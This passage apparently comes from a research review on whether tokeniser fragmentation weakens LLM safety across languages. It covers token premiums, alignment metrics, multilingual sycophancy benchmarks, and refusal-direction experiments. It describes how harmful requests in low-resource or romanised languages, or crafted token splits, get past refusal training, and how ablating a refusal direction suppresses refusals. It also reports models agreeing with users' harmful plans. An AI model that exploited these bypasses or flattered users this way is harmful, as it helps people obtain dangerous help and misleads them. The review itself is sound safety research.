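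OpenAI's newer o200k tokeniser has a vocabulary twice the size of GPT-4's. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, found that this lowered the premium for Hindi from 4.78 to 1.57, and for Odia, a language of eastern India, from 12.48 to 5.01. But the premium for Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script, rose from 12.76 to 13.72. A tokeniser from the Indian company Sarvam has a premium of only 1.81 for Santali, so the script is not the obstacle.

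Serval's measurements on translated news show how widely current tokenisers differ. Each figure is the number of tokens needed for every English token.

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
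| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Arimbur and colleagues and Serval have both developed tokenisers of their own, but the counts are easy to repeat.

Tokenisers do not always split low-resource languages heavily. Wolof, a West African language with little digital text, uses the Latin alphabet and has a premium not far above that of French. Hindi has far more text, but its premium on Qwen3 is more than twice Wolof's. Somide's figures for Bambara, another West African language, show the effect of script within a single language. On o200k, Bambara has 2.41 tokens per word in Latin script and 10.86 in N'Ko. A safety study that groups languages only by their resources therefore mixes lightly and heavily split ones.

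Developers can reduce the inequality when they build a tokeniser. Parity-aware BPE, for example, chooses merges that favour the languages the tokeniser compresses worst. Improving an existing model is harder, because the model must learn a vector for each new token. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokeniser using a simple method, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) reports a larger gain from adding vocabulary to XLM-R, an older multilingual model. Amharic's fertility fell from 2.07 to 1.49, and Tigrinya's from 3.13 to 1.69.

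### From tokens to hidden states

A model first replaces each token with a learned vector called an embedding, then updates that vector layer by layer. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Within each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward step, made up of many small units called neurons, processes each token separately.

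A word with its own token enters the first layer as a vector that training has fitted to that word. If the tokeniser instead splits ሰላም into its nine bytes, the early layers have to assemble the word from them. The first byte, E1, also begins Burmese, Georgian and Khmer letters, so its vector can carry very little meaning.

There is causal evidence that the vocabulary affects what a model learns. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Lesci and colleagues that giving a piece of text its own token can make the model assign it up to 17 times the probability it would have as two tokens. But *TokEval* also cites experiments in which minimising the number of tokens did not reliably improve performance. Claude models are also very capable in English, even though Claude's current tokeniser used about 84,000 tokens in Serval's measurements for an English text that the other tokenisers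 covered in 52,000 to 54,000.

### Measuring alignment with MEXA

To find out whether unequal splitting keeps languages apart inside a model, researchers need to measure how similarly the model represents translations. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) provides one such measure. It takes n sentences and their translations in another language, and computes one vector for each sentence at each layer. The vector is a weighted average of the hidden states of the sentence's tokens, with more weight on later tokens because their hidden states can include more context.

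The next step is to calculate the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two vectors point in almost the same direction, between every sentence in one language and every sentence in the other. If cᵢⱼ is the similarity between sentence i in the first language and sentence j in the second, then

MEXA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. MEXA is therefore the share of translation pairs that are closer to each other than either sentence is to any other sentence in the opposite language.

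An invented example with three sentences shows why Kargaran and colleagues do not simply average the similarities.

| | Arabic 1 | Arabic 2 | Arabic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English 1** | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| **English 2** | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| **English 3** | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The true pairs, on the diagonal, have an average similarity of 0.92. Unrelated sentences average almost as high, at 0.88, because the vectors in these models tend to point in similar directions whatever the text means. The second English sentence is closer to the first Arabic sentence than to its own translation, so MEXA is 2/3.

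A high MEXA score is very unlikely to arise by chance. With 100 sentences and random similarities, each pair has a 1 in 199 chance of passing. Across nine open models, the scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with results on multilingual comprehension and knowledge tests, so MEXA is a good indicator of general ability in a language. Kargaran and colleagues did not test whether it also indicates safety.

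### An experiment that changes only the tokeniser

Existing models differ in their data, size and training as well as their tokenisers, so comparing them cannot isolate the tokeniser's effect. To isolate it, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 models from scratch. Each has about 1 billion parameters and 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. Of these models, 23 trained on a single language (English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese). The other 16 trained on 30 billion tokens each, in equal parts English and one of the other four languages. All the text came from collections filtered in the same way.

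All the tokenisers used Unigram and had about 64,000 tokens. They differed only in the languages in their training text. The "starved" tokeniser covered 419 languages, which left little of its vocabulary for any one of them. Another covered 20 languages, and the "fair" one covered just the five in the study, in amounts adjusted for their byte premiums. Each language pair also had its own tokeniser. Unlike most commercial tokenisers, which favour English, the starved tokeniser is short of English tokens too.

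A fairer vocabulary raised MEXA scores substantially in layers 0 to 8. In layers 9 to 15, scores were already high with the less fair one. The advantage appeared after 2 to 5 billion tokens of training and lasted until training ended. Scores did not always rise as the tokeniser covered fewer languages. French changed little between the 20-language and five-language tokenisers, and Chinese scored lower with its own two-language tokeniser than with the five-language one.

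The correct answers to factual questions also became readable at earlier layers. The model seems to reach the meaning of a sentence sooner when it has fewer tokens to combine, which may explain the better alignment.

The researchers also tested whether the two languages share stored knowledge. For a fact that a model knew in both languages, they found the 100 feed-forward neurons that mattered most to the answer in each. They then switched off each set in turn and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell in one of the languages. The transfer rate of the damage is

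(d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

where d_own is the fall after switching off that language's own neurons, and d_cross is the fall after switching off the other language's. The b terms are the falls caused by neurons for a different fact, and subtracting them removes damage to factual recall in general. A rate of 1 means that the other language's neurons matter as much as its own, and 0 means that they have no specific role.

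For French, this rate rose from 0.34 with the starved tokeniser to 0.56 with the two-language tokenisers. For Arabic, it rose from 0.10 to 0.33, and for Chinese it barely changed. The rise for German, from 0.51 to 0.61, is weaker evidence because the damage from English neurons fell. The rate rose only because the damage from German neurons fell more.

A better tokeniser also improves the model overall, partly because each token covers more text, and this overall improvement could have produced these gains by itself. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of vocabulary among training checkpoints of equal quality. About three quarters of the gain in alignment remained, as did about half to two thirds of the gain in shared knowledge.

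### Alignment rose but transfer did not

If the languages share more inside the model, learning English might be expected to help more with learning Arabic. Von Rad and colleagues tested this by comparing each bilingual model with a model that had read the same amount of the target language and nothing else:

transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text in the target language. If the Arabic-only model has a loss of 1.000 and the bilingual one 1.005, transfer is −0.5%, so adding English made predictions slightly worse. The researchers measured loss in bits per byte. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) shows that this unit biases comparisons between languages, but here the number of bytes cancels out of the fraction.

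The table sets the transfer scores, averaged over the four language pairs, beside one of the alignment results.

| Languages in the tokeniser | First layer with MEXA of at least 0.90 (English–German) | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Alignment occurs three layers earlier in the bottom row than in the top row, but transfer from English does not improve. The small differences between rows in transfer from English are consistent with chance (p = 0.42). The result for transfer into English is less clear (p = 0.07), though every row is within half a percentage point of the average.

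The language pair mattered more than the tokeniser. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and harmed Arabic and Chinese, and this order was the same with all four types of tokeniser. Poor tokenisation therefore does not fully explain the barrier between scripts. Script may not fully explain it either, since Arabic and Chinese differ from English in much more than their writing, and the study has only two pairs that share a script and two that do not. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, at one small size, and all five languages have plenty of text. The effects could be different for Amharic or Odia, which tokenisers split much more severely.

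### What this means for refusals

None of the 39 models had safety training, and the researchers gave them no harmful prompts, but the results suggest how a tokeniser could affect safety. If English safety training teaches a model to refuse on the basis of representations that Arabic shares, then a poor Arabic vocabulary means that an Arabic request activates them in a later layer. However, alignment between the two languages was high from layer 9 onwards even with the tokeniser that had a poor Arabic vocabulary. If refusal depends mainly on those later layers, a fairer vocabulary might have little effect on it.

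The flat transfer scores measure whether reading English helps a model predict Arabic text during pretraining. Safety depends on a different kind of transfer, in which a model learns to refuse in English later in training and then also refuses in Arabic. Better alignment could help with the second kind even if it does nothing for the first, so the flat scores do not show that tokenisers are irrelevant to safety.

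A high MEXA score also does not guarantee that a model refuses harmful requests equally often across languages, because MEXA only compares distances between sentence representations. If the representation of every Arabic sentence shifted slightly towards those of harmless requests, each could still be closest to its own English translation. MEXA would then stay high, even though the model might no longer refuse some harmful requests in Arabic.

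The trained models are public, so researchers could test this directly by giving the 16 bilingual models the same safety training in English and then comparing their refusals in the other language. Models this small may follow instructions too poorly for the results to be clear, so a convincing test would probably need larger models trained in the same controlled way.

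## Whether token splitting weakens safety or distorts its measurement

According to the fragmentation hypothesis, heavy token splitting is one cause of the safety gap between languages. The tokeniser breaks a harmful word into many small tokens, most of which also occur in unrelated words. The model then forms only a weak representation of the word's meaning. Safety training, mostly in English, has taught it to refuse requests it clearly represents as harmful, so the weak representation may not trigger a refusal.

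If token splitting weakens safety, a better tokeniser would make a model safer in Amharic without any Amharic safety training. Otherwise, the model might need less compute to process Amharic, but it would not refuse harmful requests more often.

Token splitting can also distort safety measurements. Some tests average a model's scores over tokens, and many limit the length of answers in tokens. Results can therefore differ between languages even if the model behaves the same way in each.

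### Agreement with users in 38 languages

The main evidence for the hypothesis concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or propose something harmful. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. In one prompt, the user plans to evade tax through an offshore company and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. The researchers supplied two answers, one that agreed and one that called the plan illegal. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, and recorded which answer scored higher.

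The prompts covered 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities, and the six models made about 1.1 million of these forced choices. The table gives the share in which they chose the agreeing answer. The "zero-shot" languages are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the data used to teach models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14) | Zero-shot (5) |
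|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M are the exceptions. They were about as sycophantic in the low-resource languages, 11 of which are South Asian, as in the high-resource ones, but much more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages.

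Shah and colleagues report that fertility correlates strongly with sycophancy in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. They argue that Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M avoid the problem in South Asian languages because their tokenisers handle those scripts efficiently, and that it returns in Khmer and Lao because fertility rises again. They call this "causal evidence" that safety depends on vocabulary coverage.

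The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not change any model's tokeniser. A language with little training text usually has high fertility and little safety data, and often has its own script. Any of these could raise sycophancy. The paper uses the same two exceptions to argue that training data coverage is what matters.

Serval's token counts also fit the tokeniser explanation poorly. Llama 3's tokeniser uses about three and a half times as many tokens for Khmer, relative to English, as Gemma 3's does. Yet sycophancy rose slightly less from the high-resource to the zero-shot languages in Llama (11.1 percentage points) than in Gemma (13.1 points). Khmer is only one of the five zero-shot languages, so the comparison is rough.

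Another problem is that the fertility figures are inflated for three of the five zero-shot languages: Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Shah and colleagues count tokens per word and use spaces to find the words, but these languages do not put spaces between words, so a "word" can be a whole phrase.

Their regression does not separate the possible causes either, and it does not include fertility. Adding language family and script to the resource group explained much more of the variation in sycophancy, but the 38 languages span ten families and 18 scripts. Thirteen of those scripts are each used by only one language in the study, so the regression fits those 13 languages perfectly, whatever the reason for their rates.

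It is also unclear whether the models became more agreeable or just understood less. A model that could no longer tell the two answers apart would give a rate of about 50%, and most of the higher rates in the table lie between 40% and 57%. Shah and colleagues report rates above 70% for several models on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Guessing cannot explain those rates, but a consistent bias in the scoring could.

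The results by topic also suggest a general problem. If splitting mainly stopped models from recognising harmful words, sycophancy should rise more on illegal activities than on diet or entertainment. Between high-resource and zero-shot languages, Mistral's sycophancy rose by 28.8 points on safety-critical topics and 29.0 on neutral ones. Sarvam-M's rose somewhat more on safety-critical topics (40.9 points against 34.6), but the other models showed little difference between the two types of topic.

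### Why longer prompts were not less safe

The main evidence against the hypothesis is that Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between token length and τ, the extra difficulty of a prompt in a particular language. They divided the token count of each translated MultiJail prompt by that of the English original and compared this ratio with τ. The correlation across all nine languages was 0.011 (p = 0.55), and when each language was tested separately, it was not significant in seven of them. With 315 prompts in each language, the margin of error for the overall correlation is only about ±0.04 if the prompts are independent.

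This is compatible with a correlation across languages. If a tokeniser used about six times as many tokens for one language as for English, and this made every prompt in that language harder to refuse by the same amount, a comparison of languages would show the effect. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the effect would be part of γ, the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt, or δ, a particular model's weakness in the language. Since τ covers only what remains after γ and δ, it would be near zero whether a prompt had 5.5 or 6.5 times as many tokens as its English version.

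Comparing prompts within one language helps isolate the effect of token splitting, because the prompts share a script and training data. If splitting alone weakened safety, the more heavily split prompts should have been less safe. They were not, which is evidence against a simple effect of prompt length.

Zhang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against the fragmentation hypothesis, which is about how harmful words are split. If one word in a 40-token prompt splits into five tokens instead of two, the prompt becomes less than 8% longer, but that word could be the harmful one. Zhang and colleagues also used OpenAI's tokeniser library for all five model families, so the counts are only approximate for other developers' models. DeepSeek's tokeniser, for example, splits Hindi much more heavily than OpenAI's o200k does.

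The two studies also measured different behaviour in different models. Zhang and colleagues graded commercial models' answers. MultiJail contains no Khmer, Lao or Burmese.

### Separating splitting from training data

Possible causes also vary together in studies of general ability. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared fertility with accuracy for ten models on five school and university subjects. Higher fertility went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, 24 of them statistically significant. But according to the paper, languages with little training data also tend to have high fertility, so the relationship probably reflects both fertility and scarce training data.

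In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured a direction in Qwen3-32B's hidden states that separates its usual assistant behaviour from role-playing, in 31 languages. After they controlled for each language's share of web text, fertility no longer predicted the size of the direction (p = 0.54), but it still predicted its similarity to the English direction (p = 0.005). Fertility may therefore have some effect of its own on how a model represents its role. However, the direction they measured is not the refusal direction, and a language's share of web text is only an estimate of its share of Qwen's training data.

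Other tokeniser checks provide little evidence about the hypothesis. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that two multilingual tokenisers could represent all its prompts without an "unknown" token, and concludes from this that script coverage does not cause safety differences between South Asian languages. But those tokenisers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, not to the chat models in the study. A tokeniser can also split a word into nine bytes without producing an unknown token.

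### Changing the split but not the text

Researchers can test the effect of splitting more directly by giving a model the same text split into different tokens. The word "harmless", for example, could be one token, two tokens ("harm" and "less"), or eight single letters. A tokeniser always chooses the same split for the same text, so the other splits are unfamiliar to the model.

Models cope well with unusual token splits in English. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance with random splits and 90.8% with one token per character, even though they had never seen such splits in training. Splitting a word into pieces therefore does not necessarily destroy its meaning.

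Changing the token split reduces accuracy more in other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages with questions on reading, mathematics and knowledge. The table gives the average fall in accuracy relative to the normal split.

| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
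| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The loss was greater for languages that the tokeniser already splits heavily. Most of it remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only alternative splits whose length was within 5% of the normal one, so the extra length was not the main cause and the position of the boundaries matters.

Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment is good causal evidence that splitting can affect a model's comprehension, but it does not measure the normal disadvantage of a high-fertility language. A model that always sees an Amharic word as nine bytes can learn that sequence during training, whereas the experiment uses sequences the model has not learned. Ghosh and Jyothi also measured accuracy, not refusals, though they cite earlier work showing that carefully chosen splits of harmful English text can get past a model's safety training.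 Splitting can therefore weaken refusal in principle, but how often normal tokenisation does so remains unclear.

### Changing the script

Writing Hindi or Chinese in Latin letters also changes the tokens. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Claude models would open a web page to help with harmful requests written in the usual script or in Latin letters. The models opened the page for 43.4% of the requests in Hindi in Devanagari and 69.7% in romanised Hindi. For Chinese, the rate rose from 43.9% in the usual script to 74.4% in Latin letters.

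Romanisation did not help, although it should have if the original scripts were the problem. However, the researchers used ITRANS for Hindi, a technical spelling system that looks unlike most informal romanised Hindi, and Pinyin for Chinese, which gives many different words the same spelling. Both probably made the requests harder to read. The experiment shows that a Latin script does not protect a model, but it cannot separate the effect of token splitting from that of unfamiliar spelling.

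The four models opened the page for 39.1% of the requests in English. The rate was higher in Igbo (73.3%) and Haitian Creole (about 79%), which also use the Latin alphabet, and in Lao (about 76%), which has its own script. The number of bytes per character did not usefully predict the rate (r = −0.16). Script therefore explains little of the difference, and the amount of training text is a more likely cause.

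Nawal and colleagues also asked the models to summarise each request in English and say whether it was harmful. The summaries stated the user's goal correctly for 94.7% of Lao requests, close to the 99.8% for English. The models recognised 78.7% of the Lao requests as harmful, compared with 90.5% in English. So they usually understood the Lao requests but recognised harm less often, which is compatible with a weaker internal signal of harm but not with a general failure to read heavily split text.

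*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports the opposite effect of romanisation. Across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages, the measured failure rate fell from 75.5% in the native scripts to 41.6% in Latin letters. Most of its prompts wrap harmless Wikipedia text in instructions typical of a jailbreak, and a model fails if it complies. A model that struggled to read the romanised text and declined to answer would therefore appear safer. Nawal and colleagues' test measures more directly whether models refuse harmful requests, although opening a page is not yet a harmful answer.

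### How averaging over tokens distorts scores

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers normally use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum. Log-probabilities are negative, and a value closer to zero means the answer is more probable under the model.

Long answers tend to score lower because their scores sum more token log-probabilities. Shah and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the number of tokens. Suppose a refusal has a total log-probability of −12 in two languages, but takes 6 tokens in the first and 24 in the second. Its average is −2.0 in the first and −0.5 in the second, so it seems much more likely in the second language even though it is equally probable in both.

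Part of this distortion cancels out in Shah and colleagues' test because both answers are in the same language. If a tokeniser doubles the length of both, the same answer still ranks higher. But the tokeniser may split the two answers unequally, as in this invented example.

| | Agreeing answer | Refusal | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | −40 over 20 tokens = −2.0 | −45 over 25 tokens = −1.8 | Refusal |
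| Language B | −40 over 80 tokens = −0.5 | −45 over 75 tokens = −0.6 | Agreeing answer |

The totals are the same in both languages, but the test would record the model as sycophantic only in language B. A correlation between fertility and sycophancy could come partly from such cases, but nobody can tell from the published rates how common they are. Shah and colleagues released their data and code, so other researchers could score the answers in several ways and see whether the gap remains.

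### Bits per byte and whole-sentence scores

Bits per byte is a common alternative to averaging over tokens. It converts the total log-probability to bits and divides by the number of bytes in the text. This byte count does not depend on the tokeniser, so the measure can be used to compare tokenisers on the same text.

Bits per byte is not suitable for comparing languages, because scripts need different numbers of bytes for the same content. Suppose a sentence has a total of 48 bits in both English and Burmese. If the English version takes 40 bytes, its score is 1.2 bits per byte. With a byte premium of 5.10, the Burmese version takes 204 bytes and scores 0.24. Lower is better, so the model seems to predict Burmese five times as well.

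*Apples to Apples?* tested how much these biases matter by comparing 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of each other, so every language had the same content. The average score per token correlated at −0.93 with the number of tokens in the test text, and bits per byte correlated at −0.94 with the number of bytes. In both cases, longer text made a model look better. The total score for a whole sentence did not correlate significantly with the number of tokens, bytes or characters.

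The paper also tested GPT-2, an old OpenAI model trained on English. Its average score per token, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, was 3.91 for English and 2.25 for Russian. By this measure, it was better at Russian. The totals per sentence were 99.34 for English and 248.56 for Russian, which puts English ahead, as expected. The tokeniser split the Russian sentences into about 110 tokens each, compared with about 25 for English, and many of the extra tokens were easy to predict, which lowered the Russian average. On a test of grammar, GPT-2 chose the correct sentence 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian, where guessing would give 50%.

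Whole-sentence totals require accurate translations and assume that a translation contains about as much information as the original. They also require a large enough sample, since the rankings in *Apples to Apples?* became stable only with around 500 sentences.

Totals favour the shorter answer, so they are a poor way to compare an agreement with a refusal. Bits per byte would work better, because the measured length of each answer no longer depends on the tokeniser, and the difference between scripts mostly cancels out when both answers are in the same language. The best measure therefore depends on whether a test compares languages or answers.

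Meister measured bits per byte on 215 languages, most of which were missing from the training data of both the tokeniser and the model. Models whose tokenisers split the text more tended to have lower, and so better, scores (a correlation of −0.57).

### Token limits that cut off answers

Tests in which models write their own answers avoid these scoring problems but usually limit each answer to a set number of tokens. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, for example, allowed 256 tokens in all 12 of their languages. With the o200k tokeniser used by GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, 256 tokens are enough for about 210 words of English. Based on Arimbur and colleagues' token premiums, the same limit allows the equivalent of about 134 English words in Hindi and 42 in Odia.

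The effect also depends on the model. Somide reports that Amharic and Tigrinya need 6 to 10 tokens per word with most tokenisers but only 2.8 with Gemma 4's. A limit of 256 tokens would therefore allow 26 to 43 words with most models and about 91 with Gemma 4.

Cutting off an answer can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. Some answers in the joint government exercise opened with a warning before giving harmful instructions. If such an answer is cut after 40 words, the judge may see only the warning, so the answer looks safe. If an answer describes the topic before refusing, the cut could remove the refusal. A rule that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, as in part of *IndicJR*, would then label the answer unsafe.

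Researchers can reduce this problem by setting a higher output token limit for languages with a higher token premium. They can also report the share of answers that reached the limit in each language. If that share is 2% in English and 60% in Odia, the unsafe response rates are not comparable.

### An experiment to isolate the tokeniser

The clearest test would extend von Rad and colleagues' design to larger models, trained identically except for the tokeniser, and then give them the same safety training in English. If the target language were Amharic, one tokeniser would have many Amharic tokens and the other almost none. Both should split English in the same way, so that any difference in Amharic refusals does not come from how well the models learned to refuse in English.

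Identical training is hard to define for two models with different tokenisers. If both are trained on the same text, the one with the poor tokeniser processes more tokens and uses more computing power, but if both process the same number of tokens, that model is trained on less text. An experiment comparing them would need both versions. Native speakers should then grade the models' answers to harmful and harmless Amharic requests, with token limits that allow equally long answers. A separate comprehension test would show whether a model had refused a request or failed to understand it.

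The fragmentation hypothesis predicts that the model with more Amharic tokens in its vocabulary would refuse more of the harmful requests that both models understood, without refusing more harmless ones. If the refusal rates were the same, the cause would have to be something else, probably the training data.

No published study appears to measure how tokeniser choice affects refusals. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 123 models and 54 tokenisers, and finds that tokeniser choice matters most for languages with little training data, but it measures how well models predict text, in bits per byte. *TokSuite* (2025) comes closer because it looks at behaviour, though it does not report refusals either. It finds that tokeniser choice affects how well models handle small changes in the text, with similar results at 300 million, 1 billion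 and 7 billion parameters.

Researchers could run a cheaper experiment on existing models by changing the split of only the harmful word in a request, then doing the same to a harmless word of similar length and frequency. If the first change reduced refusals more than the second, the model's recognition of harm would depend on how the harmful word is split. Repeating the experiment in several languages would show whether the effect is stronger where fertility is high. However, the altered splits would differ from those the model learned in training.

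## How models represent refusal in different languages

Changing how a request is split into tokens can show whether a refusal changes, but not what happens inside the model between the request and the answer. Researchers study that by examining the hidden states, the vectors the model computes for each token. This requires access to the model's weights, so the evidence comes from open models. Most of the refusal experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

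### Building a refusal direction

A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word. By the last of these, the hidden state can carry information about the whole request, and the model is about to choose the first word of its answer. Researchers record the hidden state at this point for many harmful prompts and many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other:

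r = (mean hidden state for harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state for harmless prompts)

This "difference in means" is the refusal direction, r. Each layer gives a different direction, so researchers choose the layer whose direction most influences refusals. A prompt's score is the position of its hidden state along r.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers (5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B), but this invented example uses two. In English, the harmful prompts average (6, 2) and the harmless ones (2, 2), so the refusal direction is (4, 0) and a prompt's score is its first number. Suppose the model refuses whenever this score is above 4, whatever the language.

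| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Direction | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 1), (6, 2), (7, 3) | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) | (4, 0) | 3 of 3 |
| Language A | (1, 6), (3, 7), (5, 8) | (0, 6), (2, 7), (4, 8) | (1, 0) | 1 of 3 |
| Language B | (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6) | (−3, 4), (−2, 5), (−1, 6) | (4, 0) | 0 of 3 |
| Language C | (2, 5), (2, 6), (2, 7) | (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) | (0, 4) | 0 of 3 |

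Language A's direction is parallel to the English one (their cosine similarity is 1), but its harmful and harmless prompts overlap along that direction. No threshold would sort more than four of its six prompts correctly. Parallelism depends only on the averages, so it does not show that a model can tell individual harmful prompts from harmless ones.

In language C, the two groups are clearly separate, but along a direction at right angles to the English one, so every prompt gets the same English score. In language B, the direction is parallel to the English one and the groups are well separated, but the model refuses nothing because all the scores are too low. A lower threshold would fix this in language B but would not fix the problem in language A.

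The usual measure of separation is the silhouette score. For each prompt, it compares a, the average distance to the other prompts in the same group, with b, the average distance to the prompts in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score, averaged over all prompts, is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and around 0 or below when they overlap. Calculated from the first numbers alone, it is 0.65 for English and −0.20 for language A. It is also 0.65 for language B, because the score does not depend on the threshold.

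### PolyRefuse and the case for a universal direction

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind XSafety, tested whether languages share a refusal direction. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, takes harmful prompts from three English benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts into 13 other languages. Each language has 572 harmful test prompts. A guard model judged the answers after they were translated back into English.

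The table shows the share of harmful prompts each model complied with, followed by the silhouette score, for the five languages that have both figures.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% / 0.50 | 9.6% / 0.39 | 0.4% / 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% / 0.22 | 13.5% / 0.24 | 1.4% / 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% / 0.23 | 14.9% / 0.20 | 3.1% / 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% / 0.24 | 21.0% / 0.21 | 4.5% / 0.28 |
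| Yoruba | 82.9% / 0.32 | 74.0% / 0.29 | 56.6% / 0.23 |

A response counted as compliant if the guard model did not find a refusal. Compliance was below 15% in every European language except Dutch in Qwen (16.1%). It was higher in Korean (29.2% in Llama and 23.4% in Qwen) and Japanese (25.0% and 22.2%), although both languages have far more training text than Yoruba. The same Llama model rarely understood the Yoruba prompts in Anyanwu and colleagues' study, so many of the 82.9% of Yoruba responses counted as compliant may have been confused answers rather than useful help.

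The refusal directions of different languages were close to parallel. To test whether these directions cause refusal, the researchers removed the English direction from the models' hidden states, and refusals fell sharply in the other languages too. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had much the same effect. Adding a direction increased refusals. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

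If languages share the direction, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues attribute it to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts, as in language A. The silhouette scores support this when English is compared with the other languages, since English scores highest in all three models. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scored higher than German, even though the models complied with more than five times as many harmful prompts in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's harmful prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even when the harmful and harmless groups are close together. Another possibility is that the groups are separate but lie in the wrong place, as in languages B and C.

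### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so the evidence for a universal refusal direction came mainly from languages with plenty of text. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian), and repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B. Belarusian is in class 3 on Joshi and colleagues' resource scale, and the other two are in class 1.

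| Language | Compliance | Compliance after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

Here, separation and compliance mostly vary together. Belarusian behaves much like English. Its refusal direction is closely aligned with the English one, and adding the English direction makes the model refuse almost every request. In Bashkir and Tajik, doing so only halves compliance. Their directions also diverge from the English one, so they lack both parallelism and separation.

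Yoruba's silhouette score of 0.085 is well below the 0.288 that Wang and colleagues found in the smaller Qwen model. The comparison covers only two models, at different layers, but it suggests that one model's silhouette score is a poor guide to another's.

Poor translation could also explain some of the weak separation. If translation into Bashkir garbles a harmful prompt, its hidden state may resemble that of a harmless prompt because the text no longer makes a clear harmful request. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three target languages, checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

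### Correcting for a ceiling

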